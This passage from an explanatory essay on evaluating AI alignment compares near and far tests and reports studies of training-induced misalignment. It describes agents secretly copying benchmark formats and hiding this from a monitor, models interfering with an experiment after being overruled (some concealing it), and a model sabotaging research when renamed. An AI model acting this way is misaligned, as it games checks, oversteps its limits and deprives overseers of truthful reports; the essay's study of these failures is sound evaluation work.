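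This is the transfer of an answer pattern between tasks described in the first section, except that here it lowers the score on the second task. The model learned to recommend keeping the data, or to choose between the options it was given, and did the same where it should have objected. Checking training examples individually can't reveal the fault, because none of them is wrong.

The experiment makes the effect easy to produce because each training set recommends one kind of behaviour throughout, and the researchers designed each test question to match a training question. Bakman and colleagues also tried something closer to ordinary practice. From Dolly, a popular instruction dataset, they selected 391 examples in which the model is asked to choose among options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. In the matching test, the model is asked which applicants to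 avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee, with options such as older, disabled and immigrant applicants. Training on the selected examples raised misalignment on such questions more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did. The effect might be much smaller after training on all of Dolly, because the other examples would dilute the selected ones.

On the privacy test, adding 4,000 safe responses on other subjects, four times the size of the original training set, did not reliably reduce misalignment. Adding just 50 good responses to questions from the test domain returned misalignment to its starting level, and for gender equality 25 were enough.

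This is training on test-like data again, but here it seems to be the right remedy because the fault is narrow and the researchers know where it lies. However, they split the test set at random, so the 50 training questions came from the same collection as the remaining test questions. Results on those remaining questions therefore can't show whether the repair extends any further. If the repair data covered mobile apps and smart homes, a test on medical or school records would show more about how far it extends.

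### Using near and far tests together

A test close to the training data can overstate improvement, as with the honeypots, or reveal damage that a distant test misses, as with privacy. Developers therefore need both kinds, and more of one can't replace the other. Strict holdout rules can remove useful close tests. A filter that removes every test question resembling a training question would remove the smart-home question, although a subject filter like EMERGE's might keep it.

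Developers have to base near tests on the training data. For each behaviour the data teaches, they can ask where it would be wrong and write questions of the same form about those situations. If a dataset teaches a model to give direct answers to medical students, the near test might include patients who ask the same questions about an overdose. General safety benchmarks won't reliably include these questions, because their creators don't know what the developer trained on.

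Far tests should change the form of the situation and the kind of failure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* provides some evidence on how to improve results on such tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods for ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once without seeing any test items, and the researchers hid a further benchmark from them. For every failure, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Varied targets seem to help here much as they did when Apple's researchers selected pretraining documents to match several benchmarks.

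The ten hidden benchmarks vary in how closely they resemble the ones the agents were optimising. For power seeking, the hidden test used new games from the same benchmark. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the test moved from text to an agent with tools. The researchers also ran audits in which another model invented new scenarios, and the trained models did better in nearly all of these too. A Claude model ran and judged the audits, but the rules banned training data written by the agents or by any larger model, so a style shared by the judge and the training data is unlikely to explain the result.

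The rules also banned any use of benchmark data. In 10 of 1,601 proposals, an agent tried to build training data that copied a benchmark's format and to hide this from the monitor. Chen and colleagues count this as cheating, a stricter standard than most human developers apply to themselves. None of the ten reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

They relaxed the separation in a final experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the same kind of audit had guided the search, so the 65% is weaker evidence of general alignment than the results on the hidden benchmarks.

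Far tests also become less useful as models improve. Once every new model has a perfect score on the blackmail scenarios, those scenarios can no longer distinguish a safe model from one that has only learned to handle blackmail scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) introduces new ones. In one, a project leader has overruled an AI research agent's objection to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored a perfect 0% on the older test, interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11.

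The new scenario shows that a perfect score on the old one didn't rule out other unauthorised actions. These rates don't rank the models or predict behaviour in real use, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and had adjusted this scenario mainly against those two models.

Small changes to an old test can also help. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when their scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour depended on the name. A developer can easily vary names, tools and system prompts after training. If the developer then trains on the variations that led to bad behaviour, the next test needs situations that differ in more than those details.
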